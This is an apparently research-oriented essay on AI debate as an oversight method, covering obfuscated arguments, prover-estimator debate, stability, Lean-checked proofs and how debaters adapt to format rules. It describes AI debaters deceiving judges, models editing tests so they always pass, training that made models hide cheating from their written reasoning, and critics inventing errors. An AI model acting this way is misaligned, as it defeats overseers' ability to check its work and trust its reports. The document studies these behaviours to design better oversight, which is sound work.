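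Cooperation also looks better in this comparison partly because the debates went badly. Judges who read separate arguments from the two models, with no exchange between them, were right 57% of the time. Moving from debate to separate arguments therefore accounts for about 8 of the 13 percentage points, and discussion adds the other 5. Jiang and colleagues tested stronger judges with only one pair of models, and there debate did slightly better than discussion.

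Jiang and colleagues gave the models a shared goal instead of opposing ones, required them to look for a crux, and let them change their answers. Because they made these changes together, the study cannot show which of them helped. A useful test would keep the debate competitive and require only that both sides name the crux, so that the judge could concentrate on one disputed point.

The method also assumes that the models are trying to find the truth. A deceptive model could pretend to be persuaded, or lead an honest model to a false crux where the deceptive model's case looks strong. If both models then agree on the wrong answer, neither has any reason to point out its flaws to the judge.

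## Debate rules that break an argument into checkable parts

If two debaters have to name the point they disagree on, the judge can ignore most of the rest of what they said, but that point may still be too hard to settle. In a recursive debate, the debaters treat it as a new claim, split it into subclaims, choose one to dispute, and repeat until the judge can check what remains. If every claim rests on ten others, six levels deep, the argument has a million claims at the bottom, but the judge has to check only one of them because the debate follows a single path down.

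*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one AI reviewing a large code change written by another. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The other AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a software library, and the other AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

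An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, instead requires debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. The author would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short.

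### A structured format for claims and objections

As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup*, a team at OpenAI developed a detailed recursive format in 2019. People stood in for the AI debaters and argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Debates in free text fell short of this, partly because dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. The new format had these rules:

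1. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims. The position and the claims together may take up at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater may object to the other's claims, or to the way they fit together, in at most 250 characters.
3. A debater who faces an objection either concedes it, which adds it to their argument, or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.
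5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debaters reach a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last dispute. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

In the team's worked example, the dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to whether there are five or four primes up to 10, and then to whether there are two or one "between 5 and 10". The word "between" is ambiguous. If the range includes 5, it does contain two primes, but the total then counts 5 twice. If the range starts after 5, nothing is counted twice, but the only prime in the range is 7. The dishonest debater wants to see which part the opponent attacks before choosing a meaning.

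Cross-examination prevents this. A debater may ask a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement, a question of up to 200 characters. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the questioner will attack, so it has to commit to one meaning, and the questioner can quote its answer to the judge. In theory, cross-examination would let two perfect debaters settle any problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

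An obfuscated argument can still satisfy all of these rules. Its claims can be short and explicit, and the dishonest debater can answer every question about them consistently. Under this format, an argument counts as correct if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues already recognized that a dishonest debater could exploit this with an argument too big for either side to understand.

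Reversing the burden of proof would hurt honest debaters, whose arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano diagrammed honest arguments about their physics problems. The diagrams covered less than half of each argument but already contained 20 to 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim at the bottom of a diagram to side with the honest debater on it, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

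They concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it were it wrong. This can be true if the argument is short, or if it is robust enough to be wrong only when it has many flaws. Later theorists defined "robust enough" precisely.

### Probabilities as scores

An honest debater who cannot find the flaw in an argument can still say how likely each claim is to be false. The debate rules must then reward accurate probabilities, and a simple vote for the better answer does not. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever's estimate was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100.

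A proper scoring rule awards points so that debaters expect the highest score when they state what they believe. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what turned out to be true. Over 100 claims like this one, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points by exaggerating on each of the 98 true claims and loses about 5.3 points on each of the two false ones, for a net loss of about 8.6 points.

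Debaters must also be able to say how claims depend on one another. Suppose the honest debater is sure that claims A and B are not both true but has no idea which is false. Giving each a probability of 50% suggests a 25% chance that both are true. The debater needs to say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has a 0% chance if A is true.

A scoring rule works only if someone eventually finds out whether the claim was true. In a recursive debate, the judge finds out only about the last claim, several levels below the main question. The protocol therefore needs a way to connect a debater's probability for the main claim with the probabilities for the claims beneath it.

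### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras first published prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each of her subclaims is true. Alice then has to find a probability that Bob got wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in a bad argument, and if neither debater can locate it, he wins.

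1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that each answer is right. Alice receives a small starting reward, which is larger if Bob thinks her answer is likely.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then lists the subclaims that settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together, they imply a new probability for the current claim. Alice gains if it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
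4. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Bob's probability for it carries over, and the debaters return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of levels, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob was and whether she predicted the direction.

Bob's payoff is always the opposite of Alice's. On average, her payoff at each stage is

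r^k × a × (new probability − old probability).

Here a is 1 if Alice said Bob's figure was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. k goes from d (the number of levels) down to 0. At the last stage, the judge's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces the new probability. The starting reward is r^(d+1) times the probability Bob gave to Alice's answer.

Since r is less than 1, the stakes rise at every stage. If Bob lies about the main claim and later tells the truth about the subclaims, his probabilities become inconsistent, and he loses more at that stage than he gained from the lie. He could avoid the inconsistency by lying slightly about each of many subclaims, so the protocol must also limit how much small errors can add up.

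### Stable and unstable arguments

Suppose that each of Alice's subclaims has at most a small probability ε of being wrong. Her argument is ρ-stable if, whatever the value of ε and however the errors occur together,

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

When ρ is low, small doubts about the parts produce only a small doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this definition in 2026 because the 2025 version used conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three co-authors who joined for the revision found and fixed the error.

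Suppose Alice argues that more than half of 12 studies support a drug, and eight of them do. Two of those eight would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 8 ÷ 2, or 4. If each study has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 40% chance. (This worst case requires the errors to come in pairs. Independent errors would do much less damage.)

Suppose Alice gives a forty-step argument that a bridge is safe, and every step must be right for the argument to hold. Here ρ is 40. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, then each step has a 97.5% chance of being right, but the argument certainly doesn't prove that the bridge is safe.

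The margin for error matters more than the number of subclaims. If only seven of the 12 studies supported the drug, a single mistake would overturn the majority and ρ would be 7. If Alice had three measurements that agreed and any two were enough to establish her conclusion, ρ would be only 1.5.

Suppose each argument has a single level, so the judge can check any study or step directly. The protocol sets r to 1 ÷ ρ, using the highest ρ it allows. If that is 4, the starting reward is at most 0.0625, the consistency check has a weight of 0.25, and the judge's check has a weight of 1. The table gives Alice's average payoff in these two cases, and she is right in both.

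| Alice's argument | Bob is honest | Bob denies the conclusion but is honest about the subclaims | Bob lies consistently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight of 12 studies support the drug | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All forty steps are right | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

To deny the majority consistently, Bob has to lower his probability for each of the eight good studies to 75%. When Alice picks one and the judge confirms it, she gains 0.25. Bob would have lost less by being honest. Against the forty-step argument, he can say that exactly one step is wrong and assign each step a probability of 97.5%. Alice then gains only 0.025 when the judge confirms a step, so Bob does better by lying.

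In the final case, Alice is dishonest. One of the forty steps is false, but neither debater knows which, and Bob gives the same probabilities as before. Alice gains 0.025 if she picks one of the 39 true steps and loses 0.975 if she picks the false one, so her average gain is zero. She cannot profit from obfuscation, but she would have earned only slightly more if all forty steps had been true. If each step rested on another forty, an honest Alice facing the same kind of lie would earn only 0.000625 per debate, and detecting the difference might take thousands of training debates.

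### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one result about honest provers and another about all provers. An honest prover earns, on average, at least

1 ÷ ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator, however powerful. This property is called completeness. It requires a stable argument, and it requires that Alice know the right answer to every subclaim she might have to defend, as well as to the main question.

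The other property, soundness, limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For any strategy that Alice adopts, Bob has a reply that holds her average payoff to at most

c ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here c is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly, and η is a small error that Bob can reduce with more computation. With one level and a limit of 4, an honest Alice earns at least 0.0625, while an Alice who answers 80% of questions correctly (c = 0.8) earns at most 0.05 plus η. Soundness holds even if her argument is unstable and nobody can answer her subclaims.

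Together, the two results imply that training should lead Alice to answer nearly all questions correctly, provided Bob has time to find his best reply to each version of her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. Developers could also use Alice's average payoff to check whether training had worked, because the payoff would fall below the honest level if she often gave wrong answers.

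Several limitations reduce the practical value of these results. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice if she uses few subclaims, but the bound on his work grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs the strategy using the correct answers, which nobody would have during a real debate, so training would have to find it another way. Soundness also holds on average over many questions, so Alice could still win with a wrong answer to a particular one.

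The proofs also define truth at the bottom level as whatever the judge decides. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of simple claim, Alice has a reason to steer the debate towards such claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this problem open, along with the possibility that debaters could hide information in their subclaims.

### The true claims that a prover cannot win

To stop obfuscation, Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that Alice will lose some debates in which she is right. She needs only one stable argument for her answer, even if many unstable ones exist. But if every argument she can find is unstable, she loses even when both debaters know her answer is correct. Ofgem's limit on tariffs similarly removed some useful tariffs along with the confusing ones.

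Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by saying that people should distrust an argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements. If each of forty judgements has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all forty are right is only 36%. The judge would be right to reject that argument even if its conclusion were true.

This defence is weaker when the debaters know more than the judge, as the experts did in the physics debates. Prover-estimator debate removes the incentive to obfuscate but does not give the judge a way to tell a long, sound argument from an obfuscated one, so it solves only half of the problem that Barnes and Christiano posed.

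Unlike a household that loses its favourite tariff, Alice can sometimes create a suitable replacement. A programmer who cannot show that every line of code is right can write overlapping tests, so that the case for the code holds even if a few tests are poor. Training would reward Alice for finding such evidence. How often this is possible outside software is an open empirical question.

### Testing stability directly

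Li and colleagues replace Bob's probabilities with a simpler rule. Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ from the structure of her argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues from that subclaim until the judge can check a claim.

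In the example of the 12 studies, Bob picks one of the eight that Alice says support the drug. If her conclusion is false, at least two of those eight claims must be false, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. In general, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance at each level, and so at least a 1 in ρ^d chance over d levels. The debaters repeat the debate until Bob would almost certainly have caught a lie.

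With three levels and a limit of 4 subclaims per claim, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, and running 300 debates gives about a 99% chance. If each claim rested on 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would require checking 970,299 claims. Spot checks are enough here because the rules allow Alice to use only arguments for which spot checks work.

Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false. An honest Alice who has a stable argument always wins. Li and colleagues also guarantee that Bob can expose a false answer to any individual question, whereas the earlier protocol's guarantee held only on average over many questions. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

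But the new rule doesn't help with unstable arguments. If Li and colleagues' example had 50 papers out of 99 in favour of the claim, Bob would have to check all 50, since one mistake would overturn the majority. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol needs a number of checks roughly proportional to ρ^d if its only information about the bottom-level claims comes from asking people to judge them. For three levels of forty necessary steps, that is on the order of 64,000 checks. A protocol that needed fewer would have to use another source of information, such as a pattern in how people's judgements relate to one another.

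Both protocols also require everyone to agree in advance on how subclaims combine. Otherwise, a debater could make any argument look stable by choosing a convenient rule. For example, Alice could say that the bridge is safe if most of the forty steps are right, which would reduce ρ from 40 to 2 and make the argument worthless. The judge must therefore be able to confirm that the subclaims, if true, would establish the conclusion. How they do so is often easy to state precisely in mathematics, but in medicine it may be the hardest part of the dispute.

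Neither paper reports an experiment with AI systems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with looser versions that keep the two debaters' different roles and the explicit probabilities.

### What a proof checker verifies

The strictest format a debate could impose is a proof that a computer can check. Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which a mathematician or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem and a proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in their lecture notes, *Lean*, that a small trusted program called the kernel checks the proofs, so nobody needs to trust the proofs themselves. The kernel confirms that every step follows from earlier results, the definitions and a few axioms, which are statements accepted without proof.

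A long proof is no harder for the judge than a short one, because the kernel checks every step. Obfuscation also stops working. In the factoring example, one of the dishonest debater's two claims is false and so has no proof, and the honest debater doesn't need to know which one is false.

Mathematicians now have to decide how much to trust such proofs when AI writes them. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from a group of mathematicians who use Lean, argues that Lean code is important evidence that a paper is right, but that readers should test AI-generated code before relying on it. The post disagrees both with people who assume that a paper with Lean code must be right and with those who think the code means little because Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantees and an AI system may find ways to cheat.

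Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, an audit of 26 proofs on a small website, lists four questions taken from that post:

- Does the code state the theorem that the accompanying text describes?
- Does it compile?
- Does it use only the axioms that the text mentions?
- Does a second, independently written kernel also accept it?

A program can check whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses and whether a second kernel accepts it. These checks matter because someone could cheat by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom or by getting around the kernel. But a person has to read the code to tell whether it states the right theorem. In the audit, six kernels accepted all 26 proofs, yet 13 of the website's descriptions overstated what the code had proved.

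### When the theorem is not the one intended

Suppose a debater claims that a business plan never loses money and offers a Lean proof that revenue minus costs is never below zero. If the debater has defined revenue and costs as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the theorem is true of every plan, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The proof contains no mistake, but the judge is wrong to think it shows that the plan never loses money.

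In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files to demonstrate tricks of this kind. One was an honest proof, five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one treated 1 as a prime number. All seven compiled. Checking the axioms exposed two of the tricks, and running the proof through the kernel again exposed a third. The other three depended on misleading definitions and passed every automatic check, so only someone who read the definitions would have noticed them.

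A theorem can also differ from the intended one without any trick. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to a passage from the Xena Project's post, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code did not state the paper's main result. One of those papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, described in the post as impressive but not the headline result.

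OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, and some of it was probably unfinished. Lean's kernel correctly accepted the corollary, which is a theorem with a valid proof. But a judge who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have concluded that the conjecture had been verified in Lean. A verified quotation can mislead a judge in the same way.

A theorem is easier to match to its meaning when mathematicians have already agreed on the definitions. In November 2026, the Lean community announced that it had "full confidence" in Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The hypothesis is short, and Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a formal version that anyone could inspect. A claim about a new business plan or new software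 has no standard version, so the debater may have to write the definitions as well as the proof.

A debate rule could require the judge, or the two debaters together, to settle the theorem and its definitions before anyone tries to prove it. If that takes too long, the opponent could object afterwards to how the claim was translated into a theorem. A judge could check a specific objection, such as "under this definition, profit can never be negative", without reading the proof. The debate would then be about a few lines of definitions instead of thousands of lines of reasoning. Long definitions could still hide a problem, particularly if they depended on many others.

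Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that debaters would have to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and would use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on evidence. This makes sense because a mathematical proof usually needs every step, which makes it unstable, while a case built from many studies can be stable but can rarely be formalized.

Some important arguments would fit neither method. The case for a bridge's safety includes calculations that an engineer could formalize, but it also depends on judgements about the soil, the quality of the steel and the traffic the bridge will carry. Lean cannot check those judgements, and if an error in any one of them would make the bridge unsafe, the argument would count as unstable in prover-estimator debate. The debater would need independent evidence for each judgement, such as a second soil survey, before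 the judge could rely on the debate.

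## Which debate rules would reduce complexity and which would move it

A format rule reduces complexity only if the judge has less to check even after debaters adapt to it. The consumer rules give some idea of where complexity might move, because each one left sellers free to change something, and they often did.

| Debate rule | Closest consumer rule | What it fixes | What it leaves free | Likely displacement |
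| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headings or numbered steps | Credit card disclosure box | Where each part of the argument goes | How much goes under each heading | More claims per heading |
| Checked quotations | Prescribed calculations in investment documents | The exact words of the source | Which words to quote | Accurate quotations out of context |
| One answer and one meaning throughout | Limits on raising a borrower's interest rate | The position a debater must defend | The size of the argument | Flaws that nobody can find |
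| Word limit | Fee cap | The length of some speeches | How dense the text is, and any speech without a limit | Dense claims, and steps inside definitions |
| No new evidence in the last speech | Pricewatch's cap on shipping charges | What a debater can add at the end | Everything said earlier | Extra evidence early on, in case it becomes useful |
| Probabilities for subclaims | Mexico's pension fee index | How the score follows from the probabilities | Which subclaims to make | Subclaims chosen for their effect on the score |
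| Stable arguments only | Britain's four-tariff limit | How far the conclusion may depend on a few subclaims | Which claims reach the judge | Claims that judges tend to get wrong |
| Machine-checked proof | Standard health plans in Massachusetts | Every step of the reasoning | The theorem and its definitions | Misleading definitions |

Researchers have seen complexity move in some of these ways in debates. In the physics experiments, dishonest debaters could still use obfuscated arguments after the rules stopped them from being vague, and critics under a word limit turned to bold type and accusations. The examples of misleading definitions come from people demonstrating the trick, not from AI debaters. The entries for headings and probabilities are predictions based on the card box and the fee index.

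### A 64-step argument

Suppose a solver's argument has 64 steps, all of which must be right. One is flawed, and the judge has time to check eight. If the judge picks steps at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 8 in 64, or 12.5%.

A template could make the solver group the steps under eight headings, with eight steps under each. If the judge picks one heading at random and checks every step under it, the chance of finding the flaw is still 12.5%. If the opponent can name the right heading, the judge is certain to find the flaw. Headings therefore help an opponent who knows only roughly where the flaw is, since one who knows it is in step 37 could send the judge straight there. If the argument is obfuscated, the opponent can only guess, and the chance falls back to 12.5%.

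A cap of 16 steps would raise the chance to 50% if the solver really shortened the argument. But the solver could pack four steps into each numbered one. If a packed step takes four times as long to check, the judge can check only two of the 16, and the chance falls back to 12.5%. The solver might do even better by moving 48 steps into definitions that don't count towards the cap. If the flaw is among those and the judge checks only numbered steps, the judge won't find it.

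A stability rule allows the solver to use only arguments whose conclusions hold even if a few steps are wrong, but it doesn't limit the number of steps. Suppose an argument has 64 steps and its conclusion must hold unless at least eight of them are wrong. A false conclusion then requires at least eight flawed steps, and a judge who checks eight steps at random has at least a 68% chance of finding one.

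| Rule | What the debaters do | Judge's chance of finding a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Present 64 steps | 12.5% |
| Eight headings | Opponent cannot say which heading is wrong | 12.5% |
| Eight headings | Opponent names the right heading | 100% |
| Cap of 16 steps | Solver shortens the argument | 50% |
| Cap of 16 steps | Solver packs four steps into one | 12.5% |
| Cap of 16 steps | Solver hides the flaw in a definition | 0% |
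| Stable arguments only | Solver needs eight flaws to reach a false conclusion | 68% |

The 16-step cap excludes sound arguments that need 64 steps, and the stability rule excludes sound arguments in which every step is necessary. Suppose a designer expects 100 flawed arguments and 100 sound ones, and 40 of the sound ones need more than 16 steps. Even if nobody gets around the cap, it catches about 37 more flawed arguments but rejects 40 sound ones. The headings exclude no arguments, but their effectiveness depends entirely on the opponent.

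### What an opponent can and cannot do

Templates should work better in debates than for consumer products, because a debate judge has help from an opponent who gains by exposing flaws, while a credit card applicant reads the disclosure box alone. However, the opponent also gains if the judge accepts a false objection, and may fail to convince the judge of a valid one.

Kenton and colleagues tested these two skills separately by training a critic on solutions from a fixed solver. In one version, the critic had to classify each solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

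The critic could apparently recognize more errors than it could convince the judge were there, which is another reason to try numbered steps with a critic present.

The rules must also specify what happens when the judge finds a flaw. In these experiments, the judge had to rule on the solver's final answer, not on the reasoning. An answer can be right even if a step is wrong, so a judge who accepts an objection to step 37 may still have to solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of the advantage debate should have in theory.

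A designer could instead make the outcome of the debate depend only on the disputed step. This would greatly reduce the judge's work, but it would reject correct answers because of minor slips. Letting the solver repair one step might save some of those answers, but it would also give a dishonest solver a second chance to hide the flaw.

The critic may need to learn alongside the solver. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debates worked no better than having no critic if the critic did not train or if the debate could end in a draw. But they also mention other research that imitated training by selecting the best of many sampled debates, and in that research improving the critic added little.

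### What the designer controls

Indian fund companies got around the ban on one fee by selling another kind of fund. A debater has fewer ways to get around a rule, because everything it tells the judge passes through software that the designer controls. The software can count definitions, quotations and footnotes toward a word limit and reject a speech that exceeds it. Designers have not always used this power. Kenton and colleagues left the opening solutions outside their word limit, and in those solutions the solver continued to take shortcuts and occasionally said the problem itself was flawed.

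Even a limit that counted every word would not limit how hard a message is to check. A program can count the words in "the remaining cases follow by symmetry", but it cannot easily tell whether the sentence replaces one line of reasoning or fifty. The designer therefore has complete control over the message's form but much less over this difficulty.

The designer also writes the judge's instructions, which can have unintended effects. Elasky and colleagues selected debates about programming problems in which both debaters were right, and the judge agreed with them after reading only the opening statements but disagreed after reading the full debate. The judge often invented its own counterexample, sometimes with faulty arithmetic, and used it to overrule both debaters. Elasky and colleagues suspect that parts of the judge's instructions encouraged this. A much larger judge did about equally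 well whichever instructions it had, so the danger may be greatest with weak judges.

Designers can also change the reward by penalizing debaters when the judge objects, much as a regulator can combine rare inspections with heavy fines. Suppose the judge recognizes a real flaw in any step it checks, but also wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps. If it checks eight steps out of 64, it will object to about 19% of arguments with one flaw and 7.7% of arguments with none. A large penalty could then make lying unprofitable while leaving honest debaters ahead on average. If the argument has 1,024 steps and the judge still checks eight, it will object to 8.4% of flawed arguments and 7.7% of sound ones, so the same penalty would fall almost equally on both.

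### How debaters adapt to a rule

Training rewards whatever wins, including tactics the designer did not foresee. Li and colleagues point out that AI systems learning to write software often cheat when the training setup is even slightly faulty, for example by editing the tests so they always pass. A debater could likewise treat a format rule as a test to pass with the least effort.

Tricks that please a judge on one problem often work on others. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them. They suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem may need different mathematics. A designer who tests a debate rule on new questions but keeps the same judge could therefore mistake a trick that works on that judge for a real improvement.

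Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheats not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without that pressure, words associated with cheating stayed about as common as before.

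A penalty for bold type and capital letters might similarly stop a critic from using them without stopping it from bluffing, and the judge would then lose a useful warning sign. A rule against a visible symptom is safest when the symptom itself does harm, as excess length did with a judge that favoured long critiques.

Training can also help the designer. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, then rewarded them for convincing the judge. The solvers gradually ignored the instruction and became about as accurate as solvers who had not received it, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. A format rule can use this effect if it makes honest arguments easier to win with than dishonest ones. But when a critic was told to mislead a weak judge, it kept inventing errors despite training, and the judge kept believing them.

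### Why a rule needs testing on debaters trained under it

A rule that works when debaters first encounter it may stop working once they have practised with it. Mexico's fee index worked less well once pension managers had changed their fees. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic often conceded early on, so a test then would have made it look much more honest than it later became.

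The judge's behaviour can also change without retraining. When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to write solutions that drew less scrutiny, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Testing the same judge on an untrained model's solutions would not have revealed this.

Training a debater takes a lot of compute, so researchers could screen rules first by having an untrained debater write many arguments under a rule and keeping those that best persuade the judge. If this reveals a way around the rule, there is little point in training. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence that the rule works, because a trained debater may find tactics that the untrained one almost never tries.

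The debaters in a full test must also be able to learn the game. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) to play a version of prover-estimator debate. The questions concerned passages several thousand words long, and a stronger AI model judged the final subclaims. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without clear improvement, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate from a larger model, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support.

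Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and they deny that small scale alone explains it. But they also list small models and shallow debates among the study's limitations. They rewarded the estimator for matching the stronger model's verdicts, whereas in the original protocol the estimator's payoff is the opposite of the prover's. They did not measure obfuscation. Their result suggests that a protocol with good theoretical properties may be hard to train, but it is weak evidence about how capable debaters would get around a rule, because the debaters in the study never adapted to the rules they were given.

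As a useful next step, they propose replacing free-form subclaims with a few fixed types, such as a quotation, an implication or a contradiction, each with required fields. Comparing this template with free text, while keeping the estimator fixed, would show whether the template keeps subclaims on topic and makes the prover easier to train. To detect displacement, researchers would also have to measure what the prover puts in the fields.

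### An experiment to detect displacement

A cap of 16 numbered steps would be a good rule to test, because debaters have obvious ways around it. Researchers could use mathematics problems with known answers and keep the answers out of training, as Kenton and colleagues did. Some of the problems should have correct solutions that need far more than 16 steps. A solver, a critic and a weaker judge would debate each problem under one of four conditions:

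1. The solver writes freely, within an overall word limit.
2. The solver has the same word limit and at most 16 numbered steps. Definitions don't count as steps.
3. The rules are the same as in condition 2, but each definition counts as a step.
4. The solver has the same word limit and must write 16 paragraphs of equal length, which need not correspond to steps in the argument.

The fourth condition is a dummy rule that requires equal paragraphs. If it does as much harm as the rule requiring numbered steps, the effort of following a format is probably the cause, as Kenton and colleagues suspected with their own template.

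Each condition needs several training runs, since two runs under the same rule can turn out differently. Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate certainty because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent, so a new test should compare results problem by problem. Repeating the four conditions without a critic would show whether the cap's effect depends on having an opponent.

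After training, researchers would take the debaters from condition 1 and make them follow the cap with no further practice. This gives the cap's immediate effect, like a laboratory test in which sellers cannot respond. They would then compare it with the effect on debaters who trained under the cap:

share of the benefit lost = 1 − (benefit after training ÷ immediate benefit).

Suppose the judge catches 40% of wrong answers in condition 1, 60% when the same debaters must suddenly follow the cap, and 45% when debaters have trained under it. The cap's benefit falls from 20 percentage points to 5 after training, so adaptation has removed three-quarters of it.

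The researchers should measure how often the judge accepts correct solutions as well as how often it rejects incorrect ones. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 75% of the time but cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and around 0 for one that guesses. They treated a fall in the coefficient during training as a sign that the debaters were exploiting the judge.

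The solver's accuracy needs to be measured separately from the judge's, because the two can move in opposite directions. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly fooled the judge. That result might be acceptable to someone who wants only the solver's answers, but it would be bad for someone who relies on the judge's verdict.

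Researchers should check for displaced complexity by having people or AI models rewrite a sample of arguments with one inference per step, without knowing which debate rules each argument was written under. If a 16-step argument expands to 64 steps, the cap has limited the number of numbered steps without shortening the reasoning. Researchers should also record how many of the inferences came from definitions, how long the argument takes to check, and whether its errors lie inside or outside the numbered steps.

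Debaters might also make up for lost length with more persuasive wording. Liu and colleagues gave the AI model that wrote their debates one plan fixing the facts, evidence and conclusion of each speech, and another controlling its style. Researchers could measure the effect of wording by using the same method to rewrite the trained debaters' arguments plainly and showing them to the judge again. If the verdict changes although the content has not, the wording influenced it.

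At least one judge in the final test should be one the debaters have not faced before, because tricks that fool one judge may fail on another. People should also judge a sample of the debates, because the debates that Carro and colleagues studied helped people more reliably than they helped weaker AI judges, even though the debaters were told to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic. A cap that helps an AI judge may therefore do little for a person, or the reverse.

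The researchers should count invalid speeches separately. Guan and Hou found that some of their untrained estimators appeared to score perfectly because they gave no valid probability, so the program had nothing to mark. A debater could learn to exploit a gap like that. The researchers should also count correct answers that the solver can no longer defend under the cap. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes a related point about prover-estimator debate, which is meant to return no answer when an argument is unstable. Returning no answer is safer than returning a wrong one, but the protocol would be of little use if this happened often.

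Ordinary mathematics problems may contain few obfuscated arguments, so the final test should include some that the researchers build themselves. They could adapt the factoring example by multiplying two large secret primes. The researchers would then know which of the dishonest debater's two claims was false, but neither debater could find out. These cases should stay out of training, or the judge might learn to distrust arguments about factoring.

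| Effect when debaters first meet the cap | Effect after training under it | Steps packed together or put in definitions | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge improves | About as large | No increase | The cap reduces complexity |
| Judge improves | Much smaller | Clear increase | Displacement |
| Judge improves | Much smaller | No increase | Debaters have found some other way to influence the judge |
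| Little change | Judge improves | No increase | Debaters needed practice with the format |

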